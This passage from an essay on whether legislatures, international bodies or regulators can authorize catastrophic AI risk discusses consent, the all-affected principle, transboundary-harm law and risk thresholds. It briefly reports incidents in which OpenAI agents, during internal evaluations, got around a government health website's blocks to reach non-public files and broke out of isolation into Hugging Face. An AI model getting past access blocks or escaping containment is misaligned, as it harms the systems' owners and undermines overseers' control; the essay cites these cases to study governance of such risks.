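People accept losing a vote more easily when they might win the next one. Horton and colleagues cite the political scientist Adam Przeworski for the idea that democracies are stable because no party is permanently out of power and no policy is permanently ruled out. After an extinction or a permanent loss of control, there would be no later vote for the losing side to win.

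Many theorists think a majority has no right to vote democracy away. Cordelli holds that a people can't authorize an autocratic master to rule them, and it would be odd if they could authorize a machine to do it. But accepting a risk of losing control differs from choosing to lose it. When Britain fought on in 1940, it risked conquest and the end of its democracy, and few people would say Parliament had no right to support the war. Surrender would have put that democracy in at least as much danger.

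A legislature can probably accept some risk of ending self-government when refusing that risk also threatens self-government. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites are a terrible loss, but they don't threaten anyone's power to vote. The companies' warning that a rival might build superintelligence first is more relevant only if the rival is a dictatorship and speeding up would make its victory less likely.

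Permission is also easier to defend for work that people can still stop. A law could let a company train a model as long as officials can switch it off, and require another vote before anyone builds a system that might escape their control. But it is hard to know which kind of system one has. OpenAI, for example, thought it had isolated the models that broke into Hugging Face.

### What a law would need

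These arguments suggest that a law would have to meet four conditions before a company could cite it as the public's authorization. First, it would have to be explicit. A vote settles a disagreement only if it is about the thing people disagree on, so a tax break for data centers wouldn't be enough, even if every legislator knew what the data centers were for.

Legislators would also have to be informed about the risk, just as jurors have to hear the evidence. Companies would need to give legislators their own risk estimates, including those of staff who disagree with management. The law should then state the highest total risk it allows because, as Häggström pointed out, the risks from successive models add up.

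The permission would have to be revocable in practice as well as in law. Officials would need the technical means to halt a training run, and enough warning to use them. An expiry date would also help, because the companies would need a new majority to continue, instead of opponents having to assemble one to stop them.

Finally, the lawmakers who pass the law would have to be accountable to the people it exposes to risk. Elections provide some accountability, but Cordelli points out that lawmakers can follow the public's instructions and still serve someone else. In her example, lawmakers have a mandate to pass a law that creates 1,000 jobs. They pass it and the jobs appear, but they acted only because wealthy donors had promised them favors. Cordelli thinks the law carries out the donors' will, even though the public wanted it and the favors never come. A law on AI that lawmakers passed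 to please the industry would have the same defect. Because nobody can observe lawmakers' motives directly, she recommends external safeguards, such as limits on lobbying and campaign money.

### Congress's silence

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that meets these conditions. Its members have introduced bills on frontier AI, and a few states require developers to publish safety plans, but no federal law specifies how much catastrophic risk a company may impose.

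A company could argue that this silence is a decision, since members of Congress have heard the warnings and could act but haven't. Congress has even encouraged the industry. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $50 billion for the country's chip industry. But both laws passed before ChatGPT came out, and Congress did not vote on the question of catastrophic risk in either.

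The fact that no law forbids a company from doing something doesn't mean the public has authorized it. In 1900, Americans could legally sell medicines containing opium without listing it on the label. Congress hadn't dealt with the matter yet, so we wouldn't say it had accepted the danger on the patients' behalf.

The lack of a law also doesn't show what legislators want. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. If 59 senators wanted to ban superintelligence, there would still be no ban, just as if all 100 were content to let companies build it. In one of the few clear votes on AI, in July 2025, the Senate went against the industry's wishes and voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Senators had various reasons, but the vote is hard to read as approval of leaving the companies alone.

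Congress's silence isn't explicit permission, and it includes no finding about the size of the risk. It comes closest to being revocable, since Congress can legislate at any time. But silence has no expiry date, so people who want to stop the companies have to get a bill through both houses, and past a possible veto, before the danger arrives. Accountability is weaker still, because voters can't punish a senator for a vote that never took place, and each member can blame the others. Even a recorded vote would make members accountable only to American voters, and Americans are about 4% of the people exposed.

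## The view that a risk to the world needs permission from beyond one nation

Americans make up about 4% of humanity. Donald Trump won the presidency in 2024 with some 77 million votes, slightly less than 1% of everyone alive. So even if Congress passed an exemplary law on AI risk and the president signed it, about 96% of the people exposed to that risk would have had no vote for anyone involved. Any other country's voters would also be a minority of those exposed, since even India, the most populous country, has less than a fifth of the world's people.

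Suppose the nurse who refuses the risk lives in Nairobi. An American who loses a vote on AI has a reason to accept the result, because he took part as an equal and can try to win the next vote. The nurse can't vote in the United States, so she doesn't have that reason.

American AI companies' decisions have already affected people outside the United States. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a public health website run by the Australian government, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which its models looked up statistics about Australia. The site blocked the agent, but the agent got around the blocks, reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. The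 prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman that the company had taken "way too long." OpenAI replied that it had been establishing the facts first.

The harm seems to have been small, since neither side has found any sign that the agent reached patients' records. But Australia's government learned of the break-in about three months late and had no part in deciding whether OpenAI should run such a test, even though Australia is a rich democracy and a close American ally.

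### Affected by a decision or subject to it

Under the all-affected principle, a nurse in Nairobi should have a say about frontier AI because it could kill her. The principle is appealing in simpler cases too. If a town votes to empty its sewage into a river, it seems unfair that the people downstream who drink the water had no say.

Taken literally, though, the principle would give people a say in far too much. Nozick pointed out that if four men propose to a woman, her choice will greatly affect all four, but they don't get to vote on it. Defenders of the principle usually reply that only some interests count. They could say, for example, that the suitors have no right to marry the woman, whereas the nurse has a right not to face a grave risk of death. But then the nurse's claim to a say depends on that right, and anyone who doubts the right exists will doubt the claim too.

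The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who have to obey a body's rules. It explains why a Kenyan tea grower can't vote in American elections even if an American tariff ruins him, and why an immigrant who has obeyed American law for decades has a strong claim to vote. A law that let companies build superintelligence wouldn't require the nurse to do anything, so on this principle she has no claim to vote on it.

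But a legislature with no authority over the Kenyan nurse can't accept a risk on her behalf either. The board of an apartment building doesn't have to consult the house next door about a new roof, and for the same reason it can't permit the roofers to drop tiles in the neighbor's garden. So whichever principle is right, an American majority doesn't settle what companies may do to her. To justify the risk to her, Congress would have to argue that it is tiny or that she stands to gain from it, and a company could make those arguments without any vote.

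Arash Abizadeh argues that the rival principle also extends beyond national borders. In "Democratic Theory and Border Coercion" (2008), he points out that border guards use force against foreigners as well as citizens. He concludes that if people are entitled to a say in the rules a state forces on them, foreigners are entitled to a say in border policy. Someone could extend this argument to AI, since Texas police would stop a Kenyan who tried to shut down a data center there. But they would also stop her from shutting down a bakery, so the extended argument would give foreigners a say over nearly everything in the state.

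David Miller replied to Abizadeh in 2010 that closing a border isn't coercion, because it takes away one option and leaves people with others. Even if that argument works for border controls, it wouldn't help AI companies much. A Kenyan who can't move to Texas can still live in Nairobi, but nobody would have any options left if AI killed everyone.

### Who votes on who votes

Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African columnist, asks in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* when the rest of the world consented to AI. He thinks people need to vote on it but admits he has no idea what the question on the ballot would be. It is also unclear who would vote. South Africa could hold a referendum, but the result wouldn't bind OpenAI.

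Voting can't settle who should vote. Suppose the question is whether Kenyans should have a say in American AI law. If only Americans may vote on it, they have treated Kenyans as outsiders before the count begins. If Kenyans may vote too, they already have the say in question. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people." Frederick Whelan's "Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem" (1983) made the difficulty well known among political theorists.

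In "The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory" (2005), Gustaf Arrhenius argues that the problem of deciding who gets a vote is circular only if democracy is just a method for making decisions. If democracy is also an ideal about who ought to share power, people can argue about who should be included without holding a vote first. This seems right, since slaves had a claim to vote even where free men had voted to exclude them.

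In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), Robert Goodin raises a further difficulty with the all-affected principle, which is that who is affected depends on what the voters decide. The nurse is exposed to the risk if Americans vote to build superintelligence, but not if they vote to ban it, so election officials would have to know the result before they could draw up the list of voters. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and he concludes that almost everyone in the world should have a vote on almost everything. Where that isn't practical, he suggests that countries should limit what they do to outsiders or compensate them for it.

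Goodin's conclusion makes the principle look absurd for most decisions, but it is much less strange for extinction, because everyone alive might die and there are no borderline cases. With smaller risks, it is again hard to tell who might be affected. Before June 2026, for example, nobody could have listed Australia among the countries that OpenAI's evaluation might affect.

Even if everyone entitled to a vote had one, the result would not be acceptable to everyone. In a worldwide vote, China and India would together make up about 35% of the people and the United States 4%. An American who voted against the risk and lost would be in the same position as the third passenger in Häggström's taxi, but outvoted by more people.

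### Sending danger abroad

Foreigners might be owed more than a say. Henry Shue's "Exporting Hazards" (1981) is about companies that move dangerous production to poorer countries, where safety rules are looser and costs are lower. The companies point to the jobs they bring. Shue argues that the duty not to inflict serious harm doesn't end at the border, and that a company can't fulfill that duty by providing benefits to the people it injures.

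An AI company can train a model in Texas, sell nothing in Kenya and still export a hazard to Kenyans. In one respect this is worse than Shue's cases, because a government can turn away a factory. If Kenya blocked every American chatbot, its people would be just as exposed to a loss of control over AI.

Shue's cases are worse in another respect, because his companies expose foreigners to dangers that the law wouldn't allow at home, whereas an AI company exposes its own staff and their families to the same risk of extinction as everyone else. But if Californians have a complaint about that risk, Kenyans have the same complaint, and a company doesn't answer it by saying that it treats Kenyans no worse than Californians. The gains also won't be equal unless somebody makes them so, since the shareholders and the tax revenue are mostly in the United States.

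### People not yet born

Wong notes that a requirement of explicit consent can't be met when the people affected include future generations, who don't exist yet. Others can only speak on their behalf, and a few places have tried this. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies and review their work but can't block their decisions.

Anyone who spoke for future people about AI would first have to work out what those people would want. If humanity permanently loses control of AI but survives, later generations will live with the result, and we can fairly safely assume they would have objected. Their interests are harder to judge in the case of extinction, because they would never exist to have a complaint. Some philosophers think that nobody can be wronged by never being born, while others think that the loss of every future life is the worst thing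 about extinction.

A representative who took the second view would have an overwhelming case for caution. If 10^16 people might yet live on Earth, as Bostrom once estimated, they outnumber the living by more than a million to one. Giving future people votes in proportion to their number would leave people alive now, including cancer patients who need a cure this year, with almost no influence, while giving them none would leave the decision to people who won't live to see most of its effects. A fixed limit on the risk that no vote could raise would avoid the need to allocate votes, but someone alive today would still have to choose the limit.

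### What countries owe one another

If the nurse in Nairobi can't vote on the matter, perhaps Kenya's government could give or refuse permission for her. International law already has rules about danger that one country sends into another. In the early twentieth century, fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington state. In 1941 a tribunal ruled that no country may let people use its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another. It let the smelter stay open but limited how it could operate. Courts have since recognized that every country has a general duty to take care that activities on its soil don't cause significant harm abroad.

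The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, spelled out this duty in 2001 in a set of articles on preventing transboundary harm. They apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences." The definition of risk includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm," which could describe the risk from frontier AI. An engineered disease would meet the requirement of physical consequences, but the theft of health statistics in the Australian break-in probably wouldn't.

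Under the articles, the country where the activity takes place must require its own authorization before anyone starts. It must base that decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If the assessment shows a risk, it must notify the countries likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their replies. If they object, the two sides consult and look for a solution based on a fair balance of interests. If they can't agree, the country of origin may still go ahead, but it must take the others' interests into account.

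Foreign governments therefore have a right to be heard but not to veto. A case between Argentina and Uruguay shows the limits of that right. Uruguay approved two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina without first going through the notice and talks that their treaty required. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken those procedural duties, but it wasn't persuaded that the mill in operation had polluted the river unlawfully, and it let the mill keep running.

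The nurse doesn't even have a hearing now. No federal law makes an American company get permission before it trains a frontier model, so there is no authorization for Kenya to comment on. The articles also aren't a treaty and don't bind anyone by themselves. The United States withdrew from the court's general jurisdiction in the 1980s, so Kenya ordinarily couldn't sue it there.

A treaty could give foreign governments more of a say, but treaties bind only the countries that join them, and the US Senate has to approve one by a two-thirds vote. A treaty between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers and do a lot to reduce the risk. It would be a much weaker source of permission, since the two countries have only about 21% of the world's people. If they agreed to build superintelligence together, everyone else could make the same complaint they can make now.

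### What the United Nations can do now

The UN is the obvious candidate to represent the world, and it has two bodies devoted to AI. The UN General Assembly created them and set out their powers in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It adopted the resolution without a vote, which was easier because the resolution requires little of anyone.

The first body is a panel of 40 experts who serve three-year terms. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel assesses existing research and publishes a summary report each year, along with shorter briefs. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive." The panel can't inspect laboratories, demand company records, forbid training runs, or examine military AI.

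Within those limits, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has been fairly blunt. When it released its preliminary report in July 2026, co-chair Yoshua Bengio warned that science can't guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to the panel's summary of its findings, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), stopping that incident doesn't guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents, and a local failure could spread across national borders. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control in the brief, but it also doesn't consider the uncertainty a reason to be less cautious.

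The members of the UN's AI panel come from every region, but they serve in a personal capacity, and no one elected them to accept or refuse a risk. Asking them to do so would probably be a mistake. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies depend on a fragile balance between governments' need for science that takes account of political realities and scientists' need to be free of political influence. A panel that voted on behalf of regions would soon lose that freedom, which would weaken its findings, the main thing it has to offer.

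The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups that lasts at most two days. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the first took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The co-chairs write a summary afterward. Before the high-level review of the UN's wider digital agreement, other co-chairs will try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, but nothing in this process lets a country refuse a risk.

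Only the UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every country. On September 23, 2026, it held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of advanced AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States and China are among the council's five permanent members, each of which can veto a binding decision. The council could therefore restrain American companies only if the American government agreed, and that government could already restrain them on its own.

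The US government does not currently want the world's permission. In February 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He repeated this position at the Security Council, a day after President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The government is more open to narrower deals. A State Department official saw possible benefits in coordinating with allies on some security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026), and the Center on International Cooperation describes a limited agreement with China on AI incidents.

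António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in November that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). His position applies the all-affected principle to countries instead of people. But governments find it hard to agree even on how to discuss AI. Two days later, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports.

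That vote doesn't show that 57 countries are happy to let American companies decide. The European Union complained that the draft prejudged a separate process, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poor countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue, and an invitation is of little use to a government that can't afford to send anyone.

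### Earlier risks to the whole world

People have taken risks on the world's behalf before. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 had considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. The reassuring report that Häggström quotes is dated 1946, a year after the test, so those in charge had to rely on earlier, less complete work. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped it if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, denied that there was ever such a chance.

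If Compton's figure is right, the limit allowed an expected loss of about 7,000 lives in a world of 2.3 billion people. He and a few colleagues chose the limit in secret, and most members of Congress didn't know what they were paying for. One foreign government, Britain's, had a formal say over the bomb. Under an agreement signed in Quebec in 1943, the United States needed British consent to use it against anyone else, which Britain gave in early July 1945. But the agreement was between allies and covered only the weapon's use, so it gave no say to anyone else who might have died if the atmosphere had caught fire.

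The test is a poor precedent for AI companies. It took place in secret during a war, and even then the reported limit on risk was more than 30,000 times lower than Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI. The war also explains why nobody asked the rest of the world for permission. AI companies don't have that excuse, since they announce their plans to investors.

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a better precedent for people who think the world's permission is unnecessary. Before it started in 2008, some critics feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The 20 European countries that then ran CERN, the laboratory that built it, had about 7% of the world's population and asked nobody else for permission. Opponents sued in Hawaii and applied to the European Court of Human Rights, but neither court stopped the machine.

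Few people now think that CERN wronged the other 93% of the world's population, probably because it had a very good argument that the risk was negligible. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce, without destroying it. Physicists anywhere could check this. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg warned in "Probing the Improbable" (2010) that a calculated risk of one in a billion means little if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation contains a mistake. But the physicists had more than one independent argument, which made it less likely that all of them were mistaken.

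If an AI company could show, with evidence its rivals and critics could check, that its next model had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, it would seem to need the world's permission no more than CERN did for its collider. No company has such evidence. CERN could point to cosmic rays, which have hit the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. There is no comparable record for superintelligence, and the people who build AI systems disagree about the risk by several orders of magnitude.

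Geoengineering is a closer parallel to AI, because experts disagree about it and everyone would live with the results. The Oxford Principles treat geoengineering as a public good and call for public participation, open publication of results, independent assessment of impacts, and rules in place before anyone deploys the technology. The participation principle, which Wong says is based on the all-affected principle, tells researchers to notify and consult the people affected "wherever possible" and asks for their consent only "ideally." These qualifications make it closer to the hearing in the International Law Commission's articles than to a veto.

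Even this standard has not been met in practice. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulfur dioxide in Mexico without asking the Mexican government, which soon announced a ban on such experiments. In the Planetary Security Initiative's *Hacking the planet* (2025), the lawyers Ash Murphy and Mario Prost describe failures by official bodies. Britain's research agency ARIA approved money for outdoor geoengineering trials in 2025. Its directors decide what to fund with little peer review, freedom of information law doesn't cover it, and it can fund experiments in other countries.

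Efforts to involve the UN in geoengineering have failed for opposite reasons. The United States resisted outside oversight in 2019, while several governments later opposed a UN expert panel because they thought it would make the technology seem normal. A world body for AI could stall in the same way, with some governments refusing any limits on AI and others refusing to discuss terms for allowing it.

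Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that a refusal doesn't always deserve respect. They think states and citizens who withhold consent to solar geoengineering can be overruled if they are the main contributors to the emissions that made it necessary. This view is attractive because people who cause an emergency have less ground to complain if the response to it harms them.

An AI company can't use this argument against the nurse, because she has done nothing to create the danger from AI and Kenya has no frontier developer. It counts more against the United States, whose companies have done the most to create the risk and whose government refuses international controls on it. If a large contributor to a danger loses the right to refuse the remedy, other countries would be entitled to impose controls that Americans had rejected, though in practice they would have no way of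 doing so. Here too, the argument is weakened because a country may be a main contributor even when many of its people had little to do with the cause, as with Americans who have campaigned against superintelligence for years.

### The case for leaving it to national democracies

Requiring every government's permission would give a great deal of power to people who have no right to it. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimated that 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. Anyone who doubts that Altman speaks for the nurse should also doubt that a dictator speaks for the people he imprisons. Yet North Korea's leader would have a veto over a technology that might cure diseases, and he could demand payment for his consent.

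Votes in the General Assembly don't follow population either. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India has well over a billion, but each has one vote. Requiring governments to be unanimous would raise Hansson's problem again, with governments in place of individuals, because agreement would be unlikely even if nearly all of them were favorable. If each of the UN's 193 members had a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others, all of them would agree about one time in seven. With a 5% chance, they would all agree about once in 20,000 times.

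A worldwide veto, like a two-thirds rule in Congress, would favor the status quo. If every country had to agree before anyone built superintelligence, probably no one ever would, and people would go on dying of diseases it might have cured. The companies' defenders are therefore right to worry about vetoes. At present, though, the most important veto favors the companies, because no international rule restricting AI can bind the United States unless it agrees.

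Some philosophers think there are deeper reasons to keep democracy within national borders. Sarah Song argued in 2012 that people can vote on equal terms only if they have secure rights, a common public life and enough solidarity to accept losing, and that only states have supplied these on a large scale. Christiano similarly doubts that the whole world is a "common world," because people have much more at stake in their own country's laws than in most global decisions. His reason doesn't apply to extinction, in which everyone has about as much to lose, but Song's still does, because there is no worldwide press or party system through which eight billion people could argue about AI before they voted.

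An elected legislature such as the U.S. Congress can compel witnesses and pass laws that marshals enforce, and voters can remove its members. If none of this is true of any world body, then perhaps a decision by Congress is the best permission anyone can get, and insisting on more would leave the companies with no one's permission. A government that waited for international permission might also lose its lead to one that didn't wait.

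I find this persuasive as a reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't show that Congress can accept a risk for Kenyans.

The best available proxy may decide for an unconscious patient, but not for one who is awake and has chosen her own doctor. Kenya has an elected parliament that could speak for the nurse if it were consulted. Its answer would carry more weight than a dictator's, and a sensible arrangement could reflect this, for instance by consulting every government but giving the most weight to those that their own people can remove.

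Congress could still forbid the risk, since it needs no authority over Kenyans to stop an American company from endangering them. If it let the company go ahead, it could at least follow the International Law Commission's articles by publishing the risk estimates, notifying other governments, waiting six months and answering their objections. The world would not have given its permission, but the nurse's government would have a chance to object before the risk began, which Australia did not have in June 2026.

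## Whether a regulator's approval would count

If Congress did decide how much AI risk to allow, it probably wouldn't vote on each new model. Legislatures usually delegate such decisions by writing a standard into law and setting up an agency that applies it and can refuse approval. In the Atomic Energy Act, for instance, Congress required only "adequate protection" of the public's health and safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a particular reactor meets that standard, and nobody may run one without the NRC's license.

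An AI company with a similar license could tell the nurse that a public body had examined the danger and accepted it.

### What approval could add

A regulator can judge a product independently of the company selling it. In 1960 the drug company Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, thought the safety evidence was poor and withheld approval for more than a year despite pressure from the company. By then, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Merrell may have sincerely believed its drug was safe, as AI executives may believe of their models, but Kelsey could assess the evidence without a financial stake in the drug's sale.

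After the FDA approves a drug, each patient still decides whether to take it, so the approval doesn't replace consent. A nuclear license is closer to what an AI company would need, because people downwind of a reactor can't decline the risk.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a reactor license may affect can ask for a hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has usually presumed that this includes people living within about 50 miles of the reactor. They can also go to court. In 1971 opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, persuaded federal judges that the NRC's predecessor had neglected its duty to consider environmental damage, and the agency had to rewrite its rules.

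An AI regulator couldn't hear everyone exposed to the risk, but it could publish a company's evidence, invite written objections from anyone, including foreign governments, and answer the main ones in public. Courts would have to hear challenges before a release, since a later ruling couldn't undo a catastrophe. These safeguards would give a few executives less power over the nurse, even if she lost.

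### What approval can't add

An agency can't permit more than the legislature could. If Congress has no right to accept a 10% chance of extinction on behalf of American children, or a grave risk on behalf of Kenyans, it can't give that right to an agency. A careful hearing in Washington wouldn't resolve a Kenyan's objection.

A legislature may also have to make some decisions itself. Locke held that legislators get their power from the people, so "they who have it cannot pass it over to others." Modern governments couldn't work if they followed this rule strictly, and American courts let agencies fill in the details as long as Congress gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. But in 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it settles a question of vast economic and political significance.

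That is a legal rule, but there is a good moral reason for something like it. How much risk of extinction to accept in exchange for new cures isn't a detail for experts to fill in. Suppose Congress told an agency to keep AI "reasonably safe," and the agency took this to allow a 2% chance of extinction. Legislators could truthfully say they had never agreed to that risk.

### What AI laws now require

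AI laws differ in whether they make a company disclose what it is doing, submit to an audit, or get permission. The table covers the main laws and the three major proposals before Congress.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Does release need permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Disclosure | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure | No |
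| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Disclosure and a yearly audit | No |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models in force | Reports to the regulator and a duty to reduce risk | No, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Checks by outside verifiers | No, but the government could block a dangerous model |
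| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing against government standards | No, but the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on December 3 | Checks by outside verifiers, then a license | Yes |

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents to the state. Developers write these frameworks themselves, and some write very little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that Musk's company xAI complies with a bare-bones document, although Musk often warns about superintelligence. New York's law is similar, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of the 15 days allowed under SB 53, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An earlier version, which the state legislature passed in 2025, would have banned releasing any model that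 created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm," but the final law dropped the ban.

Disclosure gives people some of the information that informed consent requires, but no way to refuse. An audit adds a check on whether the company keeps its promises. Illinois is the first state to require annual audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But a company that has promised little can pass its audit and still be dangerous.

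The EU goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control. Developers don't need approval before release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them and to order a model off the market. The delays to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in 2025 applied to rules for uses such as hiring software, not to these duties.

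All three proposals in Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. A 2025 Senate bill would also have kept advanced AI off the market until it met safety criteria, with the Department of Energy in charge (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also impose civil penalties and let states pass stricter laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). But most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

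The FRONTIER Act requires the least of companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the July version left developers to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. Hashim and colleagues find that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, though it would let the government block dangerous models.

Approval at release may also come too late. OpenAI was running internal tests when its models broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health website, so a license to release them wouldn't have covered those tests. The SAFE AI Act deals with this better than the MONITOR Act seems to, because it would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally.

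None of the laws in force authorizes a level of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines such a risk by the size of the harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident) and sets no maximum probability. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) uses the same thresholds and mentions "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which describes a company's precautions, not the danger that remains. In Europe, most leading developers have signed a code of practice that lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. A regulator might eventually choose a figure under the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act, but Congress would not choose one itself, as Hashim and colleagues describe the bills.

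### Approval without a statute

Since June 2026 the White House has controlled some releases without a new law. On June 12 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime with no due process for the company. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were choosing who could use the newest models, though one of them denied that the White House approves releases.

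In August, the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic things outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

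It is better for officials accountable to an elected president to have the power to refuse a release than for companies to decide without answering to anyone. But the people exposed to the risk get no hearing, and a judge can't easily test a decision against an unpublished standard. The officials' approval also doesn't carry Congress's permission, because Congress never set the standard.

In September, six of the companies signed an accord with the White House on outside audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as continuing a policy of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Keeping that promise would make the companies easier to trust, but it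 would not give any public body the power to refuse approval.

### How much risk other regulators allow

Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on acceptable risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year as the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public for society's benefit. Anything higher is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

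If AI carries a 2% chance of extinction, which Aaronson once said he might accept, and the risk is spread evenly over ten years, the annual risk is 0.2%, or 1 in 500. That is 20 times the HSE's limit and 2,000 times the level it considers broadly acceptable. Aaronson gave no period, but even over a century the risk would be 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the limit.

The NRC's safety goals are stricter. In 1986 it decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to either its neighbors' risk of dying in an accident or their risk of dying of cancer. These limits come to about 1 in 2,000,000 a year for accidents and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer. A 1-in-500 risk from AI would be about as large as an American's total yearly risk of dying of cancer.

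The table shows how many times a 2% risk, and the 10% that Hubinger's estimate exceeds, would go over each figure.

| Standard | Yearly risk of death | 2% over ten years | 10% over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, limit of tolerability | 1 in 10,000 | 20 times | 100 times |
| NRC goal, cancer | 1 in 500,000 | 1,000 times | 5,000 times |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000 times | 10,000 times |
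| NRC goal, accidents | 1 in 2,000,000 | 4,000 times | 20,000 times |

The chance of extinction over ten years would have to be no more than 1 in 1,000 to meet the HSE's limit, and no more than 1 in 100,000 to be broadly acceptable.

Regulators use these figures as guides, not as strict conditions for a license. Congress had asked only for "adequate protection," and the NRC chose the American figures. So the nuclear precedent is a better argument for strict limits on AI than for letting an agency choose them.

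A defender of AI could object that the limits leave out the lives a technology might save. Regulators approve cancer drugs that kill far more than 1 in 10,000 of the people who take them, because those patients would probably die anyway. This argument resembles Bostrom's comparison with surgery and has the same weakness, since patients can refuse treatment.

### Risks that everyone shares

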